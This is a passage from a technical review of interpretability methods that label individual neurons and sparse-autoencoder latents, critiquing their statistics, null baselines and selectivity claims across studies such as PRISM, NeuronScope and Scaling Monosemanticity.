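Of the 48,013 labels tested, 22,332 were significant, compared with about 2,400 expected by chance. Only 13,164 also met the minimum effect size. The proportion varied widely between the five image collections:

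| Collection | Images | Significant labels | Also met the minimum effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 21,397 | 6,046 | 36% |
| OpenSprayer | about 10,000 | 3,888 | 56% |
| Oxford flowers | about 8,200 | 5,274 | 59% |
| Sugarcane | about 3,000 | 5,482 | 74% |
| WeedCrop | 2,822 | 1,642 | 99.9% |

In larger collections, a larger share of the significant labels described weak preferences. The collections differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern because a larger sample can detect a smaller difference. For cassava, nearly two thirds of the significant labels would be misleading descriptions of what the neurons respond to. Even a label that meets both requirements may describe a poor detector, since an AUC of 0.67 means an image without the property outranks one with it a third of the time.

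### Surprisal and selectivity in TabPFN

These tests all check whether one label fits, but Ricardo Knauer and Erik Rodner tested selectivity itself in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one concept, such as a person's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner used records of emergency-department visits to look for such neurons in TabPFN, a model trained to make predictions from tables of data. The concepts were patients' diagnosis codes. The model had 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of 12 layers.

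They first calculated the mutual information between each neuron and each code, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the code. Then they ranked the neurons. If p is the share of neurons with at least as much information about the code as this one, then

surprisal = −ln p

The top neuron has p = 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74, while a neuron in the middle of the ranking has a surprisal of 0.69. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C codes. For example, a neuron with surprisals of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a selectivity of 6/10, or 0.6, for the first code.

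Surprisal depends only on rank. For each code, one of the 2,304 neurons must rank first, even if all of them are noise, and that neuron gets the maximum surprisal of 7.74 however little information it carries about the code. A surprisal of 7.74 is therefore not evidence that a neuron represents anything.

Selectivity depends heavily on the number of codes. If we add 15 more codes to the example, each with a surprisal of 1, the neuron's selectivity falls from 0.6 to 0.24, although its response to the first code is unchanged.

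### How selective noise looks

Knauer and Rodner derived the distribution of selectivity for neurons that have no real preference. For these neurons, every rank is equally likely, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The surprisal, −ln p, exceeds a value t when p is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). Surprisal therefore follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

Selectivity is one such value divided by the sum of C of them. The shares have the same distribution as the pieces of a stick of length 1 that has been broken at C − 1 random points. The first piece is longer than s only if every break lies beyond s, which has a probability of

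P(selectivity > s) = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

This is the Beta(1, C − 1) distribution, and its mean is 1/C.

At most one code can account for more than half of a neuron's total, so the chance that some code does is C times the chance for any particular code, or C × 0.5^(C − 1).

| Number of codes | Average selectivity | Average for a neuron's best code | Neurons with a code above 0.5 | Expected number out of 2,304 |
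|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 31% | 720 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2% | 45 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.004% | 0.1 |

With five codes, nearly a third of noise neurons would appear to have more than half of their response on one concept, but with 20 codes, probably no noise neuron in the model would. We therefore can't interpret a selectivity of 0.5 without knowing how many concepts it was calculated over.

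### Two significant results out of four

For each neuron and code, Knauer and Rodner calculated one p-value for surprisal and one for selectivity. They took the smaller of the two and multiplied it by the total number of tests, 2NC, where N is the number of neurons and C is the number of codes. The smallest possible p-value for surprisal is 1/N, which becomes 2C after this correction. This is always above 1, so only selectivity can produce a significant result.

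They examined four prediction tasks and reported the neuron and code with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each:

| Prediction task | Diagnosis group | Neuron's rank for it | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5th | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
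| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1st | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant, and both would remain so after a further correction for testing four tasks. The third shows why correcting for the size of the search matters. The reported p-value implies that the calculation used 16 diagnosis groups, and in a search over that many groups, noise would produce at least one pair with a selectivity of 0.53 or higher about 36 percent of the time. The last neuron ranks first in the model for transport accidents, but that group accounts for less than a third of the neuron's total surprisal.

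Knauer and Rodner describe the selectivity as moderate, report that most neurons favour no particular code, and conclude that none is a grandmother cell. Their search found better pairs than two other methods that pick one neuron per code, but it was bound to, since it examined every pair and scored them on its own two measures.

The significant results also depend on the strong assumptions that a neuron's surprisals for different codes are independent and that different neurons' information scores are independent. The study acknowledges that layers and related diagnoses can violate these assumptions. A Bonferroni correction does not fix p-values that are wrong for this reason.

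The result for the congenital-malformations neuron suggests how this could matter. The neuron looks selective partly because it is so uninformative about the other diagnosis groups. Its p-value implies 20 groups, so its surprisals for the other 19 must average only 0.12, when noise would average 1. For a typical one of those 19, nearly nine tenths of all neurons are at least as informative as this one.

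Such neurons need not be rare. Suppose a tenth of the neurons are so uninformative that they rank in the bottom tenth for all 19 other groups. Suppose also that congenital malformations are so uncommon in the data that the ranking for them is pure chance. The chance that at least one of the top five neurons for malformations is uninformative is then 41 percent. An uninformative neuron that ranked fifth would have a selectivity of about 0.86, and the test would give it a corrected p-value far below one in a billion.

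This example is invented, and the real neuron may have a genuine preference. Shuffling the malformation codes among the patients and repeating the search would help show whether it does, because shuffling keeps the relationships between neurons and removes only their link to that diagnosis. Testing the chosen neuron on a second group of patients would also help.

### Would other images give the same label?

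A related question is whether a label depends on the particular inputs that a researcher happened to use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a score from a sample can be from its true value. For AUC, with n random inputs, a list of K concepts and a concept that appears in a share ρ of the inputs, the error is at most

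√[ln(2K/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)]

for every concept on the list at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The concept with the highest sample score is then at most twice this far below the best concept on the list.

The guarantee is valid but loose. In the invented noise layer, with 10,000 inputs, 1,000 concepts and each concept present in 1 percent of inputs, the limit is 0.23 at 95 percent confidence, but the winning scores were only about 0.09 too high on average.

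The formula also confirms that AUC is unreliable for rare concepts, and Yan and colleagues suggest using a score that needs fewer inputs in such cases. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit's activity matches the concept's presence or absence, needed the fewest in their simulations. But a very precise score can still be almost useless for judging whether a label fits. A unit that is never active, for example, has an accuracy of 99.9 percent for a concept that appears in one input out of 1,000.

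Their second method, the bootstrap, measures stability directly. It draws a new sample of the same size from the original images, with some images repeated and others left out, and runs the labelling method again. After 100 runs, it collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the runs. A neuron can have one label or many, depending on how often the top label changes between runs. With CLIP-Dissect, this took only about 30 percent longer than a single run, because the network had to process the images only once.

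Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to three image classifiers. The first two numeric columns give the average share of runs in which a neuron received its most frequent label, and the last two give the average number of labels needed to cover 90 percent of the runs.

| Classifier | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
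|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 51% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 54% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection chose its most frequent label in only 28 percent of the runs. A table with one label per neuron would not show this.

A stable label does not show that a unit is selective. A unit with an IoU of 0.4 for dogs and 0.3 for horses might be labelled "dog" in every run, although it responds to both. A random direction in a trained network can also have a stable label if there are enough images. The bootstrap is better at detecting pure noise. By a rough calculation, the winning concept for a unit in the invented noise layer would win only about a tenth of the repeated runs.

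Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the set of labels contains the right one. If the set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, any concept outside it was selected in at most five, so the set can miss the right concept only if at least 95 runs gave a wrong answer. (The printed formula gives a weaker guarantee when the set covers more runs, which seems to be a mistake.) The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so misleading images can cause the same error in every run.

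The guarantee also assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is clearly higher than every other concept's. The first assumption failed for the neuron that INVERT labelled "African chameleon" before its list included Chinese text. The second fails for any unit that responds about equally to several things, such as the invented unit B, whose scores for grass, sky and wheels were nearly the same.

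## Letting the number of labels vary: formulas, clusters and a calibrated index

The obvious remedy for a unit like B, whose three best concepts score about equally, is to give it three labels. Several methods describe a unit with a logical formula, a set of descriptions or a weighted sum of concepts, and a few of them choose the number of concepts based on the unit's behaviour. These methods don't assume that every unit has one function, but each extra label is another chance to fit noise, and most of the methods still fix the number of labels at some step.

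### Longer formulas, higher scores

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU score but replaced the single concept with a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of these ten with every concept on the list, score the results and keep the ten best.
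3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68 percent. The method worked especially well on unit 106, whose best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which includes baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, reached 0.17. "Sports grounds" describes this unit better than "bullring".

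The average could hardly have gone down, though. Every formula allowed under a limit of three concepts is also allowed under a limit of ten, so the best available score can't be lower. Beam search doesn't try every formula, but in the version that *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes, it returns the best formula from any step, so extra steps can't lower the score. The high significance that Mu and Andreas report for the increase (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹) therefore means little. La Rosa and Gilpin note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) that with no limit on length, their upper bound on the achievable IoU would rise to 1.

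It is also surprisingly easy to raise a low IoU. Suppose a formula and a unit's mask overlap on I pixels and together cover U. Adding a concept with OR brings in h new pixels inside the mask and e outside it, so the score becomes

(I + h) / (U + e)

This is higher than I / U whenever h / e is greater than I / U. At an IoU of 0.059, about one in 18 of the added pixels has to fall inside the mask, so a concept that is wrong on 94 percent of the area it adds will still improve the score.

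Noise can meet that standard if the concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on a random 50 of 10,000 inputs, and 1,000 concepts are each present on ten random inputs. The best single concept usually shares one or two inputs with the unit, for an average IoU of about 0.03. But about 49 concepts share at least one input with it. Joining ten of these with OR covers about 11 of the unit's 50 inputs and adds 89 on which the unit is inactive, so the IoU is 11 / 139, or about 0.08. The score has more than doubled, even though the unit's activity is unrelated to any concept in the formula.

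Real masks are patches of neighbouring pixels and many real concepts are common, so this example doesn't show how much of Mu and Andreas's increase is due to chance. Running the same search on an untrained network or a rotated layer would show that, but they compared different formula lengths instead.

Mu and Andreas also found that longer formulas are more distinctive. With one concept, 42 percent of the labels in use belonged to a single unit. With three it was 97 percent, and with ten every unit had its own formula. They read this as significant specialisation. However, 1,105 concepts and three operators give about 12 billion formulas of length three, so 512 units assigned formulas at random would almost never share one. Even where the differences between units are real, they don't show that any unit is selective.

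### Reading the formulas

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 of the units (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 were polysemantic.

Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose concepts are plainly related, such as several kinds of tower. Ten had formulas for a specialised version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose concepts have no obvious connection, but Mu and Andreas saw a visual pattern that could unite them. For instance, they interpret "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails.

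That may be right, but the dataset has no label for vertical rails, so the IoU can't confirm it. People also found themes in the top sentences of random directions in BERT, and nobody inspected formulas for random directions here. Without these 28 units, the meaningful share would be 47 percent.

Some of the formulas passed a more demanding test. The unit for non-blue water contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole", so making the water in a picture blue should weaken that prediction. Doing so changed the network's prediction from "swimming hole" to "grotto", and several other networks made the same switch. This is better evidence for "NOT blue" than any IoU, although Mu and Andreas picked the examples by hand.

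Formulas can also contain details that the data don't support. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length, and used it to check beam search on three networks. Beam search returned a different formula for between 9 and 39 percent of units. The loss in score was small. For the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search.

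The ties are a bigger problem. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU. Only the first formula implies that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no such scenes, so none of its images can show which formula is right.

### What an untrained network gets

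Three years later, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) supplied part of the missing null baseline in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They wanted to describe more than a unit's strongest activations, so they used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. They then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range, which gave every unit up to 15 concepts.

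Many of the formulas for weak activations were unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got a label of this kind. They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random. The table shows the results for the last layer of a trained ResNet-18.

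| Range of activations | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Strongest | 0.09 | 0% |

The range with the highest IoU has the least informative labels. Size alone could explain its high IoU. If a range covers 34 percent of all pixels and three colours cover 54 percent, their IoU will be about 0.26 even if the range and the colours are unrelated. An IoU of 0.09 for a small range can therefore be much better evidence than 0.27 for a large one.

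The comparison with untrained networks therefore gives some support to the labels for stronger activations, since a search on random activations doesn't produce them. But it compares only the kinds of label, and doesn't show how many unrelated concepts a unit responds to.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85 percent to be polysemantic, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31 percent for the strongest activations. They counted a unit as non-polysemantic only if its labels were related across all five activation ranges, a test that gets harder to pass as ranges are added. If each range had an independent 31 percent chance of failing, 84 percent of units would fail at least once. The higher figure may therefore reflect the number of ranges as much as the units themselves. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that the judgments are subjective.

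### PRISM: five descriptions for every unit

Methods for language models usually have no fixed concept list, so they need another way to allow for several meanings. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the texts that activate a unit and describe each group separately:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of the unit's activations, spread evenly over that range.
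2. Convert each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and divide the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
3. Show a language model the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster and have it describe what they share.

The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, so a low score means the unit appears to respond to several different things. To check whether a description fits, a language model writes ten texts that match it, and an AUC measures how well the unit's activations separate these texts from random ones.

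For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, while the single descriptions that Bills and colleagues generated with GPT-4 averaged 0.64. But this compares the best of five attempts with one attempt, and the average of PRISM's five descriptions was only 0.65.

Kopf and colleagues ran two random baselines that show how much choosing the best of several descriptions raises the score. When they gave each neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, the average AUC was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of the five averaged 0.65, as good as the GPT-4 descriptions. When they generated descriptions from random sentences, the best of five averaged 0.68. PRISM's 0.85 is well above both, so its descriptions contain information about the neurons.

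They also varied the number of clusters. The last column below gives the calculated average of the best AUC if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the texts and the descriptions were independent.

| Descriptions per neuron | Best AUC | Average AUC | Best AUC by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

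Going from one description to ten raised the best AUC by 0.13, but the average description got worse. Kopf and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which more clusters give sharper descriptions of the clearest patterns but split other patterns into redundant pieces. That may well happen, but the rising best score is not evidence for it, because taking the best of ten descriptions instead of one would raise the AUC by 0.14 by chance alone.

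This experiment is close to the one missing from the literature, since it varies the label budget and the study has a null baseline. However, the random baselines cover only five descriptions per neuron, and they test how well descriptions fit rather than how selective the neurons look.

### Is a fixed number of clusters a budget?

PRISM has a label budget of five descriptions per unit. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the descriptions cover all of a unit's concepts, or even the most important ones. They argue that the polysemanticity score compensates for this, because a unit with one function should get five similar descriptions. For example, one latent in a Gemma SAE got five descriptions that all mention time.

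This improves on counting labels. In a small study, seven people wrote their own descriptions of the clusters found for eight units and rated how similar the descriptions were. Their ratings broadly followed PRISM's scores. But similarity among descriptions is meaningful only if the descriptions fit their clusters.

For example, the five descriptions of a Llama 3.1 neuron were often nearly as different from one another as five taken from different neurons. The descriptions may differ simply because many of them are wrong, since their average AUC was only 0.52, about what random descriptions scored on GPT-2 XL. The neurons could also be extremely polysemantic.

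By contrast, the Gemma latents' descriptions were the most similar of any model's, which PRISM counts as monosemanticity, but their average AUC was 0.43. Part of this low score may come from the printed AUC formula, which gives no credit when a latent is equally active on two texts. A latent that is inactive on everything would therefore score 0 instead of 0.5. If the software follows this formula, SAE latents would score too low because they are inactive on most text. This would also weaken the study's conclusion that neurons have more reliable descriptions than SAE latents.

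The method also depends on strong activations. When Kopf and colleagues took excerpts from the lowest quarter of the activation range instead of the top 1 percent, the average AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.53.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of clusters vary. A language model writes several explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions. HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, then groups similar conditions. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1, depending on the layer, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

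These numbers depend heavily on how the language model words its explanations, because NeuronScope clusters the explanations rather than the texts that activate the neuron. It finds six meanings for one Llama neuron, including "#" in Python comments, the start of a comment line, faulty code and incomplete code. A reader could reasonably count these as one or two. HDBSCAN also never puts everything into a single cluster by default, so unless Liu and colleagues changed that setting, the method is biased against finding one meaning.

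NeuronScope then rewrites each explanation up to five times, choosing the best of eight candidates each time. This raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The main comparison is with NeuronScope without the rewriting. It doesn't include random directions, so we can't tell how many meanings NeuronScope would find for them.

### A polysemanticity index with a faulty null

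Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to build the null baseline into the score itself. For each channel of a ResNet-50, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most and represent them as vectors with CLIP. They divide the patches into two, three, four or five clusters, whichever gives the cleanest separation, and calculate three scores:

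- S, the silhouette score, measures whether patches are closer to others in their own cluster than to those in the nearest other cluster.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- D measures how clearly each cluster matches one text label better than the next best.

They compare each of three scores with 20 randomised versions and convert each result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means chance. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three numbers, so a unit at chance on all of them has an index of 0.125.

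For S, the randomised versions are random rotations of the patch vectors. This cannot work. If z and w are the vectors of two patches and R is a rotation, then

(Rz)·(Rw) = zᵀRᵀRw = z·w

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The dot product gives the similarity of two patches, so every pair is exactly as similar after the rotation as before. Any clusters in the data are still there, and any way of dividing the patches has the same silhouette score. It is like turning a map to see whether the towns on it are really clustered.

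Network Dissection's rotation was a valid test because it changed the units, and therefore which images activated each unit most. Gupta and Kumar instead rotate the vectors of patches they have already chosen. A valid null for S would have to break up the clusters, for example by drawing 50 vectors from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same average and spread.

The real and rotated scores should be equal, apart from random differences between clustering runs, so S should be about 0.5 for every unit. Gupta and Kumar instead report that S separates real units from the null perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. They attribute this to the rotations destroying the geometric structure, although they also state that rotations preserve distances. The test as they describe it can't produce a perfect result, which may reflect a difference in how the software handled real and rotated data. For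 the whole index in the last block of layers, they report an AUC of 0.987 in the table but 0.599 in the text.

The null for Q shuffles the cluster labels among the patches. This is a valid test of whether the clusters match the image classes better than chance, but that isn't the question at issue. CLIP places images of the same class close together, so the clusters will often match the classes whatever the unit does. A unit that responds only to dogs could pass the test if its patches cluster by breed.

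The index also does not allow for a single cluster. Even a monosemantic unit's patches are divided into at least two groups, and the other scores are then needed to detect that the division is meaningless. Gupta and Kumar report that most units with a high index split into two or three clusters, but two is the minimum possible.

The rankings of units are also unstable. The ranking based on the top 50 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking based on the top 40, and 0.21 with the ranking based on the top ten. Changing the text model behind D also gave a correlation of 0.21. Gupta and Kumar found higher scores in the last block of layers than in the one before, and concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. But Q and D reward clusters that match class labels and names, and later layers represent whole objects better than earlier ones, so later layers could score higher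 even if they were equally polysemantic.

In an experiment on ten high-scoring units, Gupta and Kumar replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the unit's activation, while one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They take this as causal evidence for the clusters. However, the drop is hard to reconcile with polysemanticity, because both patches come from the unit's own top 50, and a unit that responds to two things should respond to either. The surrounding image may matter, since a patch that suits one scene may look out of place in another.

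### Weighted concepts over the whole range

In *Beyond Top Activations*, human raters' answers favoured the labels from Linear Explanations, a method that Oikarinen and Weng (2024) introduced in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. It predicts a unit's activation on an image x as a weighted sum:

w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that the image shows concept c, according to human labels or an image-and-text model, and w is the concept's weight. A unit described as 3 × "snow" + 1 × "dog", for example, responds to both but more strongly to snow. The formulas of Mu and Andreas can't express this difference because they treat a unit as either active or inactive.

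Oikarinen and Weng fit their explanations to the whole range of activations. To test whether this is necessary, they set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's predictions changed on each image. The 0.2 percent of images that most strongly activated a channel accounted for only about 1.5 percent of its total effect, while the top half accounted for 77 percent. One channel responds to snow and skiing at its strongest activations and to dog-like animals at weaker ones, so an explanation based only on the top images would leave out the animals.

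The number of concepts depends on how much each one helps on new data. The method learns the weights on 70 percent of the images and adds a concept only if it raises the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02 on a separate 10 percent. It uses at most ten concepts and computes the final score on the remaining 20 percent. A concept that fits only the noise in the first set is therefore unlikely to raise the final score, and a longer explanation can score lower than a shorter one. In the formula search, the IoU could not fall as an explanation got longer.

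For the last layer of the ResNet-50, explanations averaged 4.7 concepts and a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Part of the lead comes from using related models to write and test the explanations. With a less closely related model as the tester, the correlation was 0.30, still the highest of the methods. A stricter test replaced the channel's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network's outputs were preserved. The explanations scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average.

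Oikarinen and Weng compared two kinds of unit in a vision transformer. Neurons inside the last block had an average correlation of 0.35, while units of the residual stream averaged 0.15. Oikarinen and Weng did not test random directions, but they expect residual stream units to be little more interpretable than random directions. Almost any direction in a trained network may therefore get part of the score that neurons get with this method.

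Even here, the number of concepts is a poor measure of selectivity. Explanations for the vision transformers averaged fewer than two concepts. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that this is because some neurons respond cleanly to one thing, so a second concept adds nothing, while others are so hard to interpret that no further concept helps.

A unit of pure noise would often end up with one concept too. Chance correlations across the 5,000 images in the second set have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the method tries ten candidates at each step. A rough calculation suggests that at least one candidate would pass the 0.02 threshold for more than half of such units, but the method would rarely add a second concept. The correlation on the final set of images would average zero for these units, so a reader could use it to tell them from the clean ones.

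## Selectivity claims tested against a matched control

Letting the number of labels vary doesn't show whether a unit is selective, since a noise unit can also end up with a single label. A better test puts two groups of units through the same procedure and compares them. A lenient judge or generous scoring should then help both groups equally. Some of the best evidence that units can be selective comes from such comparisons, though each control rules out only some alternative explanations.

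### Latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had about a million latents, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

The comparison used 100 latents and 100 neurons drawn at random. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. In a second test, Opus rated how well the text that activated a unit matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Latents again scored higher than neurons.

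Drawing the units at random prevented the researchers from picking good latents and bad neurons. But neither test included an SAE with random parts or a model with random weights, and later studies found that both can produce latents with high automatic scores. The latents' higher scores show that they are easier to describe than neurons, but not that they are the units the model uses.

The ratings also cover only text on which a unit is active, so they resemble precision and can't measure what the unit misses. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring such misses. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in each one. The latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but some weaker ones were on references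 to other bridges and tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's latents just duplicated the model's neurons. For 82 percent of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Most of the latents are therefore new directions, but a random direction would probably pass this test too, because it mixes many neurons.

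The researchers' most convincing tests of individual labels use inputs that differ in one respect. One latent was active on the misspelling "rihgt" in computer code but not on the same misspelling in English directions. It was also active on a division by zero, so "code errors" fits it better than "misspellings". Another latent was active on the name of a function that added two numbers but not one that multiplied them, although the two programs differed by a single symbol. When they forced this latent to be active, the model reported that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3. The researchers chose these latents by hand, so the results show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

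### How many shared units would chance produce?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with neurons in another way, by counting the units that several concepts share. The study used Gemma-2-2B and five collections of labelled text. For each concept, the researchers took the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units on every concept's list by the number on at least one list. For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38 percent for the model's own 2,304 neurons, 18 percent for an SAE with 16,384 latents, and lower still for an SAE with 65,536.

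A fixed number of units per concept is a kind of budget, and it can favour wide layers. Suppose each of C concepts picks m of a layer's N units at random, and let p = m/N. The expected share of picked units that at least two concepts share is about

[1 − (1 − p)^C − Cp(1 − p)^(C−1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^C]

If ten concepts are each assigned 50 units at random, the expected share of labeled units with more than one label is 9.6 percent in a layer of 2,304 units and 1.4 percent in a dictionary of 16,384. Counting shared units this way would make the dictionary look much less polysemantic than the layer, even though every choice was random.

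That calculation doesn't explain Fereidouni and colleagues' result, because they counted only units that all the concepts share. Four random lists of 80 out of 2,304 would overlap by about 0.001 percent, so both of their figures are far above chance.

Width can still matter if the lists are not random. Suppose units' average activations are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.96 between any two parts of speech. The top 80 units would then overlap by about 39 percent in a layer of 2,304 units, about 29 percent in a layer of 16,384 and about 25 percent in a layer of 65,536. The cutoff is further out in a wider layer, where small differences between concepts change the lists more. Real activations are not normally distributed, but this suggests that width could account for a good part of the drop. Fereidouni and colleagues got the same ordering when they replaced the fixed count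 with a different selection rule, which makes it less likely that width explains the whole drop.

The overlap is also an odd measure of polysemanticity. A unit with high activation on all text will be on every list, although it may carry no information about parts of speech. The overlap also misses any unit that responds strongly to just two unrelated topics out of 14. Subtracting each unit's overall average before ranking, and counting units shared by any two concepts, would come closer to measuring polysemanticity in the usual sense. The random calculation above would then be the right baseline.

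### A separability score

Fereidouni and colleagues recognise that two concepts can share a unit and still activate it at different levels. Their separability score measures how different a unit's activations are for different concepts. Let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept i, M the average of the k distributions, and H the entropy. Then

D = √{[H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k}

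D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Averaged over all units, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemma's neurons, depending on the text collection, and from 0.45 to 0.71 for the larger SAE.

This comparison may favour SAEs because distributions estimated from few activations look different by chance. Suppose a unit's activations are unrelated to four concepts, and we sort them into 20 equally filled bins. The unit would score about 0.32 with 200 activations but only 0.10 with 2,000. Gemma's neurons are active on every input, but a typical latent in the larger SAE is active on about one token in 700, so it would have only about 140 activations on the 100,000 part-of-speech examples. A unit also scores the maximum of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a latent that was active only once would score 1.

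The size of this bias depends on how the software smooths the distributions and whether it leaves out rarely active latents. Shuffling the concept labels among each unit's activations and recalculating the score would measure the bias directly.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one concept without harming the others. They multiplied each activation by one minus the estimated probability that it came from the target concept. Their score was the loss of accuracy on the target minus the average loss on the other concepts. The SAEs did better than the neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, some of which used a version of the score based on the model's confidence.

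The two parts of the score are more informative than the difference. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Text collection | Neurons: target | Neurons: others | Larger SAE: target | Larger SAE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Parts of speech (4) | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |

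On encyclopedia topics, the SAE removed much more of the target without doing more damage elsewhere, which is good evidence that its units are more selective. On news topics and parts of speech, it removed more of the target but also did more damage elsewhere. A larger difference between the effect on the target and the effect elsewhere can therefore reflect a stronger edit rather than a more selective one. When the researchers set the most active latents for each part of speech to zero, accuracy on the target and accuracy on the others both fell by 67.6 points.

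### Neurons that recur across models

Some neurons may be selective without an SAE. Dravid and colleagues looked for them among Rosetta neurons, which behave alike in separately trained models. They identified these neurons in three steps:

1. Run the same inputs through two models, using about 10 million tokens for language models or 50,000 generated images for vision models.
2. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
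3. Keep a pair if each neuron is the other's best match.

The matching requires no minimum correlation, so even a weak match can count. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of all neurons would still be paired. With N neurons in each model, there are N² possible pairs, and each has a 1/(2N − 1) chance of having the highest correlation in both its row and its column. The number of matches therefore means little without a null baseline.

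Dravid and colleagues provided two controls, one of which used untrained networks. The table shows the results for pairs of Pythia language models that differ only in their random seed.

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
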